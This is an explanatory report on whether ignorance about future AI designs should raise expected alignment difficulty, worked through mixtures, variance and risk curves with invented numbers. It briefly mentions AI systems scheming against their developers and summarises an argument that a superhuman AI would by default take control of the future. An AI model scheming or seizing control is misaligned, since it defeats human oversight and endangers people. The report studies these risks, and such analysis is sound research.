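# Whether Uncertainty About Later AI Designs Should Raise Expected Alignment Difficulty

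## What is being asked, and the three quantities it involves

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is capable enough to do otherwise. How hard this is depends at least partly on the system's design, meaning its architecture and training method. Nobody knows the design of the first general AI, a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It will probably resemble current systems if it arrives within a few years, but if it arrives decades from now, it may come from methods that no one today could describe. The question is whether this ignorance about later designs is a reason to expect alignment to be harder, or only a reason to be less sure how hard it will be.

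### What an arrival date has to do with a design

Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict human text and then train further on feedback and tasks. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward signal. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, argues that spending on computing power and the number of researchers cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond about 2030, so either general AI arrives by around then or progress slows. An early arrival would leave little time to develop anything except LLMs and their close successors, while a slowdown would widen the range of designs that the first general AI might have.

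The link between when general AI arrives and how it is designed came up in an exchange on the forum LessWrong in August 2022. John Wentworth had argued that researchers choosing what to work on need not care much whether general AI is ten years away or a hundred. He estimated that engineers could implement, test and deploy the best available alignment idea in about 18 months, and that on any longer timeline researchers should do the same thing, which is to improve the basic understanding and look for better ideas. Daniel Paleka objected in the comments that whether general AI takes less than ten years or ten to thirty is "very correlated" with whether the first dangerous models look like current ones, which does affect what research is worth doing. Adam Jermyn similarly expected general AI to look like present-day deep learning if it arrives soon, but thought that if it takes longer, architectures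 nobody has invented yet might produce it first.

Wentworth granted the correlation but argued that the architecture that takes off first determines the date, whereas Jermyn needed the date to determine the architecture. On Wentworth's view, general AI comes early if LLMs are enough and late if somebody has to find something else. He did allow that the time the current architecture would need if nothing overtook it helps determine whether something overtakes it. Jermyn accepted that and went further. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, he argued, general AI would move far into the future for a reason unconnected with any architecture, and the extra time would let researchers discover designs that are more efficient in theory but far from buildable today.

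Jermyn's example shows that a delay can help bring about a different design, but it doesn't support the idea that lateness itself makes alignment hard. In his story, as in Wentworth's, any difficulty comes from the design, and ten more years of waiting would not make a given system harder to align. The date is evidence about which system people will have to align, and the strength of that evidence depends on the cause of the delay. If LLMs ran into a limit, the system that succeeds them probably has a different design. If money ran short or governments held development back, LLMs may still be the front-runner when the delay ends, though their rivals will have had longer to catch up.

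Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, sketches a world where AI research becomes fully automated by 2035. In that world, current methods may have hit their limits and caused a lull, or progress may have continued at a slower pace. An unfamiliar design could also arrive early. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* extrapolates from the spacing of past breakthroughs to a 25% chance of another one as big as the LLM within about three years.

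### Difficulty and preparation

In this report, alignment difficulty means how much good work it takes to align a given design, regardless of how much time or staff is available. Preparation is the time, people and knowledge available for alignment before general AI arrives. People often confuse the two when they call a situation "hard", and the question about unknown designs cannot be answered without separating them.

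One way to measure difficulty is in person-years. On this measure, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* places the problem above the development of the steam engine and probably below the Apollo programme. The paper treats whether the work will be finished in time as a separate question, and is more pessimistic about it. It estimates that perhaps 10 to 20% of the work is done, and that the rest does not look on course to be ready.

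Joe Carlsmith makes nearly the same distinction in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. His "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which kinds of training lead an AI system to scheme against its developers. His "competence profile" is civilisation's capacity to respond. He says the problem profile is fixed by nature, while the competence profile is much more up to people. Designs fit this scheme a little awkwardly. How hard a given design is to align may be a fact of nature, but developers have some say in which design they build, and Carlsmith thinks it would help to know which kinds of AI development carry more risk. He also warns that a single scale of hardness hides differences between versions of the problem, since a strategy that works on one version may fail on another that is equally hard. This warning also applies to every number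 below.

Preparation can improve even as alignment gets harder. Forethought compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The later dates allow more preparation, with eight or eighteen more years of general scientific progress, more money and trained researchers, and probably a slower climb from automated research to systems far beyond human ability. Forethought weighs this against one consideration about difficulty, which is that current methods "might be unusually safe" and an early arrival is especially likely to come from them. It concludes that the overall risk of an AI takeover is quite likely lower on the longer timelines. A reader could accept that conclusion and still think that later designs will be harder to align, because the conclusion is about the balance between preparation and difficulty.

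Paleka's worry about research directions mainly concerns preparation. His example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Methods developed for transformers, the architecture behind LLMs, might fail completely on another architecture, and he thought only one line of work in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of carrying over. If he is right, a change of design would make some of what researchers had learned useless. Developers could then be less prepared for the new design even if it were no harder to align than the old one, or somewhat easier.

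### Expected difficulty, spread and risk of failure

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, even for LLMs. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that developing safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives substantial probability to alignment being as hard as the Apollo program, while allowing that it may be much easier. Anyone who thinks this way assigns a probability to each possible level of difficulty, and can ask three questions about that distribution.

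Expected difficulty is the average of the possible difficulties, each weighted by its probability. Spread is how far the possible difficulties lie from that average. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance. Risk of failure is the probability that the system is not aligned when it matters. It depends on both difficulty and preparation.

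A small example shows that the three quantities are only loosely related. The numbers are invented, and the unit can be any fixed amount of good work. Two levels of difficulty are equally likely, and alignment fails exactly when the difficulty exceeds the preparation.

| Possible difficulties | Preparation | Expected difficulty | Spread | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or 60 | 75 | 50 | 10 | 0% |
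| 30 or 70 | 75 | 50 | 20 | 0% |
| 20 or 80 | 75 | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| 50 or 70 | 75 | 60 | 10 | 0% |
| 40 or 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50% |

Widening the range of difficulties from "40 or 60" to "30 or 70" doubles the spread but leaves the average and the risk unchanged. Widening it again to "20 or 80" raises the risk to one half, because the harder case now exceeds the preparation of 75, but the average is still the same. If we start from "40 or 60" and add 10 to both difficulties, the average rises but the spread and the risk don't change. If we instead cut the preparation from 75 to 50, the risk rises but the difficulties don't change. So "later AI is more uncertain", "later AI is harder to align" and "later AI is more dangerous" are different claims, and an argument for one does not by itself support the others.

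The risk function gives the risk of failure at each level of difficulty. In the table it is a single step from no risk to certain failure, but a realistic one would presumably climb more gradually. Spread in difficulty raises the average risk where the function is convex (curving upward) and lowers it where the function is concave (curving downward).

### Averaging over designs

With several candidate designs, the calculation has two stages: how likely each design is to be the one that produces general AI, and how hard that design would be to align. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities of the designs, and m₁, m₂ and so on for their expected difficulties. Then

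expected difficulty = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

In probability theory, this is a mixture. Carlsmith's formula for the chance of avoiding failure has the same form. It multiplies the probability of facing each problem profile by the probability of coping with that profile, then adds up the results over all profiles.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that successors of today's LLMs have an expected difficulty of 40 and an unknown design has 60. If general AI comes soon, suppose there is a 90% chance that it comes from the LLM route, which gives an overall expected difficulty of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42. If it comes late, suppose that chance falls to 40%, which gives 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52. The overall figure rises by 10 because half of the total probability moves to a design whose expected difficulty is 20 units higher, even though neither design becomes harder.

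If the unknown design's average difficulty were 40, the late date would not have changed the expected difficulty, and if it were 30, the late date would have lowered it. A late arrival therefore raises expected difficulty only if the designs that gain probability are harder, on average, than the designs that lose it. An LLM of 2045 that differs enough from today's to need its own figure counts here as another design. Most of the disagreement is about two numbers: the average difficulty of unknown designs relative to that of LLMs, and the probability that should be assigned to unknown designs.

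Spread takes a little more work, because it has two sources. There is doubt about how hard each design is, which would remain if someone announced today which design will come first. And there is doubt about which design it will be, which matters to the extent that the designs' averages differ. In terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation, the two parts simply add:

total variance = average variance within designs + variance between the designs' averages

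Suppose the LLM route has a spread of 10 around its average of 40, and the unknown design has a spread of 30 around its average of 60. For a late arrival, the variance within designs is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 900 = 580. The variance between designs is 0.4 × 12² + 0.6 × 8² = 96, since the two averages lie 12 below and 8 above the overall average of 52. The total variance is 676, and its square root gives a spread of 26. The same calculation for an early arrival gives a spread of about 15. If both designs had an average of 40, the variance between them would be zero and expected difficulty would be the same for early and late arrivals, but the spread would still grow from about 13 for an early arrival to about 24 for a late one.

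This sum arises when statisticians combine several models without knowing which is right, a practice called Bayesian model averaging. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) attributes the within-model part to each model's lack of data and the between-model part to disagreement among the models. According to *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024), the choice of model does not matter very much when the within-model part dominates, but matters more than anything inside the models when the between-model part dominates.

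Something similar holds for AI designs. Wentworth thought that people who forecast arrival dates would do more useful work by asking which architecture will take off first. In the invented example, a perfect answer would remove, on average, only 96 of the 676 units of variance, about a seventh. It would still help researchers decide which systems to study, which was his main concern, but most of the uncertainty about difficulty would remain. The answer would remove much more of the variance if the designs' average difficulties were further apart. The parallel with statistics is imperfect, because a statistician can weight models by how well they fit data, but a design that nobody has described has produced no data. Its probability and average difficulty have to come from a prior, the probabilities people assign before they have any specific evidence about a design.

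There are five main answers to the question. The first is that ignorance about later designs widens the range of estimates without changing the average, since an unknown design could turn out easier or harder to align. The second is that a wider range can change the risk of failure even if the average stays the same. The third is that surprises in new technology tend to be bad, so people should expect more difficulty from a design simply because it is unfamiliar. The fourth is that today's methods are unusually easy to align, so moving away from them would probably make alignment harder. Forethought and *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* give reasons for this view. The fifth is that later methods could be easier. One reader suggested this in reply to that last post, arguing that neural networks are unusually opaque and that the older style of AI, built from explicit symbols and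 rules, would be much easier to analyse.

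## The view that ignorance widens the range and leaves the average where it was

The case for leaving the average alone is that an unknown design may lack whatever makes LLMs easy to align, but may just as well lack whatever makes them hard to align. Calling a design unknown describes only the forecaster's knowledge. People who want to raise the expected difficulty of later AI have to name something about later designs that makes them harder to align, and then they are no longer arguing from ignorance.

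### A wider range around the same average

Economists call a change that widens a range without moving its average a mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) use the term in *Increasing Risk* for one of their answers to what makes one uncertain quantity more variable than another. Such a spread moves some probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends while keeping the average the same. In an invented example, an LLM's alignment difficulty is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and an unknown design's is equally likely to be 1 or 9, so both average 5.

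Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that a spread of this kind amounts to adding noise, a random disturbance that averages zero whatever the starting value. In the example, a starting value of 4 rises by 5 with probability 3/8 and falls by 3 with probability 5/8. A starting value of 6 rises by 3 with probability 5/8 and falls by 5 with probability 3/8. The expected change is zero in both cases, and overall the result is equally likely to be 1 or 9. People who hold this view think of ignorance about a design as this kind of noise.

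The view requires the noise to average zero, and even odds of a good and a bad surprise don't guarantee that. For example, someone might think an unknown design is equally likely to be twice as hard or half as hard to align as an LLM of difficulty 5. The possible difficulties are then 10 and 2.5, which average 6.25, a quarter higher than 5, because doubling adds more than halving takes away. To keep the average at 5, the easier outcome would have to be twice as likely as the harder one. Ignorance alone doesn't settle whether to treat surprises as symmetrical in units of work or in multiples, and the view works as stated only if they are symmetrical in units of work.

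### What people expect to learn later

Someone could accept all this and still predict that alignment will look harder once the design is known. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why such a prediction cannot be a reason to raise the estimate later rather than now. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that might turn up,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

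The left side is the probability someone gives H today. The right side is the sum of the two probabilities they could end up with, each weighted by how likely they are to end up with it. The two sides are equal because E either turns up or doesn't. The same rule holds for averages, and LessWrong's entry on the principle lists "the law of total expectation" as another name for it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone puts the expected difficulty of later designs at 50, but thinks that learning the design has a 70% chance of raising their estimate to 60 and a 30% chance of lowering it to 40. The average of those later estimates is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54, not 50. If they trust this forecast, they should raise their estimate to 54 now. They then have no reason to expect new information to move it up or down on average, so the prospect of learning more is not an argument for either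 side.

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches would pretend to be virtuous. But if one of these is evidence of guilt, the other has to be evidence of innocence. Similarly, anyone who would treat an unfamiliar design as bad news for alignment has to treat a familiar one as good news. Carlsmith applies the rule more broadly, to people who weren't worried about misaligned AI and become much more worried when a model like GPT-4 comes out. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected, but people who saw it coming should have been worried already.

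The rule does allow people to predict which way their estimates will probably move. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel considers threats to human survival that at first seem plausible enough to deserve a probability of about 10%. He thinks there is about a 90% chance that understanding such a threat much more clearly would make people less worried. This is consistent with the rule because the remaining chance is of becoming far more worried. In the simplest case, full clarity would lower the probability to zero nine times out of ten and raise it to 100% the tenth time, so the average would still be 10%. One commenter used the same arithmetic to argue that Garfinkel's starting figure was too high. The commenter expected the probability of about 99% of such threats to fall to 1%, so even if the rest became certainties, the starting figure could be no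 higher than about 2%.

A forecaster may be right that an unknown design will probably be easier to align than people fear, and the average estimate of difficulty could still be correct, because a small chance of a much harder design can balance a large chance of a slightly easier one.

The estimate for a late arrival can still differ from the estimate for an early one. In the earlier invented example, expected difficulty was 42 if general AI comes early and 52 if it comes late. If both are equally likely, the overall figure today is 47. News of a delay would raise it by 5 and news of an early arrival would lower it by 5, so the changes cancel out on average, as they should.

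### Cowen's radical uncertainty and Alexander's reply

The best-known argument about what ignorance implies for AI concerns human survival, not alignment difficulty. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He thinks no one can predict the longer-term results of such radical technologies, so the right response to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. Catastrophe is a distant possibility on this view, but because every other future is too, he says its possibility should not impress anyone very much. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

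Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. (MR is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared.) The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possible versions and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

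Perhaps Cowen meant that hardly anything kills humanity, so the estimate should stay very low until somebody produces a strong argument for raising it. Alexander answers that neither alien starships nor AI above human level has a track record. People can look for similar cases, but more than one set is available. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture without dying out, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times in human evolution, a species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by Alexander's count the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Writers on LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Choosing between the two records requires an argument, and Alexander says Cowen hasn't given one.

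Cowen may instead have been counting outcomes, so that if extinction is one of a hundred things that could happen, its probability is 1%. By this method, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking up more harmless explanations for its visit. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might be long dead. The method fails because the items on such a list need not be equally likely or equally specific.

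The last version is that an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who, early in the coronavirus outbreak, told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, though nobody had shown that it couldn't. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he agrees with Cowen that things will probably turn out all right, but he rejects ignorance as a reason for believing it. He would assign 50% to a statement about which someone knows nothing, and he thinks anyone who gives a different number should give specific reasons for it.

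Alexander is right about the inference, but Cowen's case for going ahead doesn't depend entirely on it. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that the long period of stability is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. His argument is about which risk to take, and it could be sound even if the risk from AI were high, so it isn't a reason to lower an estimate of that risk.

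### The same mistake in reverse

The opposite error is to say that nobody knows how later AI systems will work and conclude that they will be hard to align. Alexander's objections apply to this argument almost unchanged, though he was writing about a different one.

In his *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that if Cowen wants true radical agnosticism, he should notice that most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds and their values, contain little that humans care about. This argument relies on counting possible outcomes, most of which are bad. But developers choose a design that they can build and that does something they want, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. Counting the designs they would never consider can't show how hard the ones they would choose are to align.

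Mowshowitz has a better argument, which doesn't rely on ignorance. He thinks that a system which is more intelligent than humans, runs faster and can copy itself will by default take control of the future, because control helps with almost any goal. This is the kind of specific argument Alexander asks for, and people can dispute it on its merits. But it applies to a very capable LLM as much as to a design from 2045. If it is correct, it raises the estimate for both and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The record of more intelligent species replacing their predecessors also applies equally to both.

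A reader of Astral Codex Ten described two defaults about the burden of proof: assuming the risk is zero until someone shows there is one, and assuming AI is risky until someone shows it is safe. They are equally arbitrary ways to arrive at a probability, but the second is easier to defend as a rule for action, because one kind of mistake may do much more harm than the other. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that people should take the danger seriously because the stakes are extremely high and nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive superintelligence. Someone who accepts this can prepare more for unknown designs without raising their estimate of how hard those designs are to align.

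Cowen thinks people fall into the pessimistic version because it is "easier to destroy than create". A person who reasons about the future from a blank slate will grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, he writes, because a story that ends in "boom!" is easier to tell than one in which everything hangs together. This seems plausible for AI designs. It is easy to imagine a system whose reasoning no one can read or whose goals no one can check, but a story in which an unknown design turns out easy to align would need details that nobody has.

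Mowshowitz replies that he almost never hears people reason this way, and that his own worry is about who will control events once humans are no longer the most intelligent agents. Cowen also argues that people find destruction easy to describe because destroying is easier than creating, but if destroying is easier, that is some reason to expect destruction. His point is a good reason not to treat a long list of imagined failures as evidence about later designs, but it doesn't show that the failures are unlikely.

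### Which average should stay the same

Alexander's rule of 50% is a problem for the view that ignorance leaves the average alone. Losing evidence moves people back towards what they would have believed without it. Under the rule, someone who thinks a danger is 5% likely and then discovers that they know nothing about it should go up to 50%, and someone who started at 95% should come down. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response similarly wrote that if we were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, the optimists would have to become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic.

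A passage quoted in the discussion of Garfinkel's original note makes the similar point that when a scientific analysis finds a very small risk, most of the actual risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a study finds a 1% risk of failure for a certain LLM, but there is a 10% chance that the study is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 30%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, nearly four times the study's estimate. Doubt about an analysis that found a 99% risk would lower the estimate in the same way, provided that the risk is lower if the analysis is wrong.

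A change of design can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher puts expected difficulty at 55 before looking at any particular design, and years of work on LLMs then bring the LLM figure down to 40. If none of that work is informative about an unknown design, the estimate for that design should still be 55. It is higher than the LLM figure because the reassuring evidence about LLMs doesn't apply to it, not because the researcher has learned anything bad about it or added a penalty for ignorance. If LLMs had instead proved unusually troublesome and their figure had risen to 70, the unknown design would look easier than LLMs.

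A mean-preserving spread needs a starting mean, and people who hold this view tend to use their estimate for LLMs without saying why. Garfinkel observes that when a risk is hard to analyse, a lot depends on the prior, because evidence and argument can only move people so far from it. He says it is unclear how to choose that prior. Some people seem to start near 50% on AI catastrophe, while others, including him, start low and wait for arguments to raise their estimate. There is even less evidence or argument about a design nobody has described, so two people could agree that ignorance leaves the average unchanged and still disagree about whether the design's expected difficulty is 30 or 60.

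## The view that a wider range changes the risk by itself

A wider range of possible difficulties can change the risk of failure even if the average stays the same. It makes failure more likely when preparation comfortably exceeds the average difficulty, because it adds designs that are too hard for the preparation available, and less likely when preparation falls well short of the average, because it adds designs that are easy enough to handle. So someone who puts an unknown design's expected difficulty at 30 and someone who puts it at 60 may also disagree about whether a wider range raises or lowers the risk.

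### Jensen's inequality

The rule behind this is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. In words, where a function curves upward, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. Write D for the uncertain difficulty, r for the risk function and E for an average weighted by probability. If r is convex over the whole range of D, then

E[r(D)] ≥ r(E[D])

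If r is concave over that range, the inequality reverses, and if r is linear, the two sides are equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of failure is 2% at a difficulty of 40, 5% at 50 and 14% at 60. A design with a difficulty of exactly 50 then has a risk of 5%. A design equally likely to be at 40 or 60 has a risk of 8%, because the harder case adds nine percentage points and the easier case removes only three. Where the risk is already high, a wider range can lower it. If the risk is 86% at 90, 95% at 100 and 98% at 110, a design equally likely to be at 90 or 110 has a risk of 92%, compared with 95% for a design at exactly 100.

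Jensen's inequality matters when people calculate risk from the expected difficulty alone. It is no reason to adjust an estimate that someone reached by averaging the risk across the possible difficulties. Scott Alexander's 33% chance of extinction from AI presumably already reflects his doubts about how hard alignment is, so raising it because of those doubts would count them twice. He would have a reason to change it only if he decided that the range of possible difficulties was wider than he had assumed.

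### Why the risk function is probably S-shaped

A probability must stay between 0 and 1. If difficulty can be arbitrarily low or high, a smooth risk function has to curve upward somewhere as it rises from 0 and downward somewhere as it approaches 1. The simplest such curve is the logistic function, which looks like a stretched S.

The logistic curve appears in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. An investor named Amber asks a security expert named Coral to advise a company that wants to build trading drones and has barely thought about security. Amber hopes some advice might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that success often follows a logistic curve, on which distances are "measured in multiplicative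 odds, not additive percentage points". She puts the odds of failure at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. By the same arithmetic, a fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

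Coral is explaining where effort pays off, and she doesn't discuss uncertainty about difficulty. But her curve also fixes what such uncertainty does to the risk. Let d be the gap between difficulty and preparation, in units chosen so that each extra unit multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7 (the number e). The risk function is then

r(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

When difficulty equals preparation, d is 0 and the risk is 50%. Coral's hopeless project has a d of about 13.8, which her advice would lower to 12.2. The project with a 15% chance of success has a d of about 1.7. Risk as a function of d is convex below 0 and concave above it.

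A fixed threshold can produce the same curve. Suppose alignment succeeds exactly when the quality of the research exceeds what the design requires, but nobody can predict that quality precisely. If it varies around the forecast in a logistic distribution, a bell shape with slightly thicker tails than the normal distribution, the chance that it falls short is the logistic function above. Better preparation shifts the whole distribution, so a given improvement changes the odds of failure by the same factor wherever the threshold is. A normal distribution would give a slightly different S-shaped curve.

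In this derivation, the curve is smooth because the outcome of the research is uncertain. Uncertainty about the design's difficulty enters afterwards, as a range of values for d. The two are easy to confuse, and counting the same uncertainty as both would exaggerate its effect.

### Optimists and pessimists

Suppose a forecaster thinks preparation is well ahead of difficulty and puts d at −3, where the risk is 4.7%. Now suppose the design is unfamiliar, and d is equally likely to be −6 or 0. The average of d is still −3, but the risk is 0.2% in one case and 50% in the other, which averages 25.1%. For a pessimist who starts from +3, a wider range lowers the risk, from 95.3% at +3 to an average of 74.9% if d is equally likely to be 0 or +6.

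The table below extends the example to other amounts of spread. All the numbers are illustrative, and each column after the second assumes two equally likely values of d, equally far above and below the average.

| Average of d | No spread | 1 either side | 3 either side | 6 either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 6.9% | 25.1% | 47.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +3 | 95.3% | 93.1% | 74.9% | 52.4% |

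With this risk function, symmetrical spread always moves the risk towards 50% and never past it. A small spread adds the most percentage points when the risk would otherwise be about 21%, and subtracts the most when it would otherwise be about 79%. Uncertainty alone can therefore make an optimist much more worried, but it can't make them think failure is more likely than success.

The date of general AI can affect the risk even if every design has the same expected difficulty. Suppose an optimist puts d at one unit either side of −3 for successors of today's LLMs, and at three units either side of −3 for an unknown design. As before, the chance of the LLM route is 90% if general AI comes early and 40% if it comes late. The optimist's risk is then 8.7% if it comes early and 17.8% if it comes late. A pessimist who centres both ranges on +3 gets 91.3% and 82.2%. If a delay brings no extra preparation,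 news of it roughly doubles the optimist's risk and lowers the pessimist's by nine percentage points.

If the delay does bring extra preparation, optimists about alignment may need a lot of it to offset the added risk from unfamiliar designs. With d at −6 or 0, preparation would have to improve by about 2.3 units to bring the risk back to 4.7%. That improvement would cut the odds of failure in each case to about a tenth of what they were, and nearly all of it is needed because of the harder case.

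By contrast, not knowing the design is mildly good news for people who already think preparation is behind schedule, if their best guess is that an unknown design would be as hard to align as an LLM. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* judged that the remaining work does not look on course to be ready.

The division between optimists and pessimists depends on surprises being symmetrical. Suppose d averages −1, where the risk is 26.9%. If d has a 90% chance of being −2 and a 10% chance of being +8, the average is still −1, but the risk falls to 20.7%. The very hard design can add at most ten percentage points, since it has only a 10% chance of occurring. The other cases have to be easier to keep the average at −1, and this lowers the risk by more than the hard design raises it. A long tail of very hard designs can therefore lower the risk even for an optimist, as long as the average stays the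 same.

### What counts as the same average

All these examples hold the average of d constant, where d is measured by its effect on the odds of failure. Earlier sections measured difficulty as an amount of work, for example in person-years. The average can stay the same on one of these scales while changing a lot on the other.

Suppose that 1,000 person-years of preparation are available, and that the odds of failure equal the work a design needs divided by the preparation. A design that needs 1,000 person-years then has a 50% chance of failure. On this assumption, d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of work to preparation, so each additional unit of d multiplies the work by about 2.7. The optimist's starting point of −3 corresponds to about 50 person-years. The possibilities of −6 and 0 correspond to about 2.5 and 1,000 person-years, which average 501. The average of d is still −3,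 but the average work is about ten times higher.

Someone who thinks in person-years would describe the same forecast differently. A design that certainly needs 501 person-years has a risk of 33.4%. Replacing it with an even chance of 2.5 or 1,000 person-years leaves the expected work unchanged and lowers the risk to 25.1%. So the spread has raised the risk from 4.7% or lowered it from 33.4%, depending on which average the forecaster held constant. The possible outcomes, their probabilities and the 25.1% risk are the same in both descriptions.

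This is because the risk function, which is S-shaped when plotted against d, has no upward-curving part when plotted against person-years. It rises from zero ever more slowly, so spread around a fixed number of person-years always lowers the risk. A steeper relationship would change this. If the odds of failure rose with the square of the ratio, the function would be S-shaped on both scales, and in person-years it would curve upward until the work reached about 58% of the preparation.

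The claim that a wider range raises the risk even if expected difficulty stays the same is incomplete without a scale for measuring difficulty. Neither person-years nor their logarithm is the correct scale. Person-years are natural for planning a research programme, and logarithms are natural for people who can only guess whether a design will be ten times easier or ten times harder. But if those people consider both outcomes equally likely, their guess already implies a higher average number of person-years.

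### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to handle problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to an order of magnitude. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and producing a machine superintelligence. He contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard but has a cost people could estimate fairly well. In his model, spending on a problem achieves nothing until it reaches a fixed threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, the chance of success rises smoothly as resources grow.

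As a rough test, he counts a difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing it. He suggests treating the distribution as flat on a logarithmic scale between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success with z resources, for any z between those limits, is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Every doubling of resources within the range adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt admits the flat shape is crude, but in his example it stays within about a factor of two of a smoother curve over the central range. He thinks this could still be an improvement on how people now estimate such things.

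To apply his formula to an invented example, suppose an LLM's difficulty lies between 10 and 100,000 units of work, and an unknown design's lies between 1 and 1,000,000. Each design's difficulty is equally likely to be above or below 1,000 units. With 10,000 units of preparation, the risk of failure is 25% for the LLM and 33% for the unknown design. With only 100 units, it is 75% for the LLM and 67% for the unknown design. The wider range again raises the risk for optimists and lowers it for pessimists, and this result doesn't depend on assuming a logistic curve.

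Widening the range of possible effort can greatly raise the mean while leaving the median unchanged. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the required effort follows a normal distribution, so that each unit of spread is a factor of ten. With a standard deviation of 0.5, mean effort is 1.9 times the median. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 14 times the median. Passing Cotton-Barratt's test would require a standard deviation of about 1.3, which would make mean effort nearly 90 times the median. Someone who says that an unknown design has the same "typical", or median, difficulty as an LLM but a wider range has therefore already raised its expected difficulty a great deal.

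Holding the mean constant also changes how a wider range affects risk. If preparation equals the mean effort, the risk of failure is about 28% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 13% with a standard deviation of 1. The wider distribution has a higher chance of very hard designs, but most of its probability has moved to easier ones to keep the mean the same. If preparation equals the median instead, the risk is 50% however wide the range is.

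Cotton-Barratt also considers people who know nothing about the scale of a problem. He starts with a power law, which treats all scales alike, and updates it on the resources already spent without success. This gives a Pareto distribution, whose long tail gets thicker as its shape parameter gets smaller. He finds no obvious way to choose that parameter from first principles, though he thinks people might estimate it from a broad class of problems already solved. The choice greatly affects expected difficulty, which is infinite if the parameter is 1 or less. Even then, the risk of failure can be moderate. With a parameter of 1 and 100 units already spent, the chance that a problem needs more than 1,000 units in total is 10%.

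He notes that a Pareto distribution also assumes the problem has a solution, and some problems don't. If there were a 5% chance that no amount of work could align a certain design, its expected difficulty would not be finite, but this would imply only that the risk of failure is at least 5%. Nobody can rule out the worst cases for an unknown design, so the risk of failure may be more useful to know than the average amount of work.

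Knowing a limit on the difficulty can also make the range lopsided. Cotton-Barratt describes a goal that people could reach by a slow, repetitive method with a difficulty of 100,000 units, though a quicker way might exist. The difficulty then can't exceed 100,000. If researchers had a laborious method that would align any design, uncertainty about the design would mostly leave room for alignment to be easier than expected. In his opposite case, the uncertain task comes with a predictable one of difficulty 1,000, so the total can't be lower than 1,000. Lengthy testing required for every design would likewise set a minimum difficulty but no maximum.

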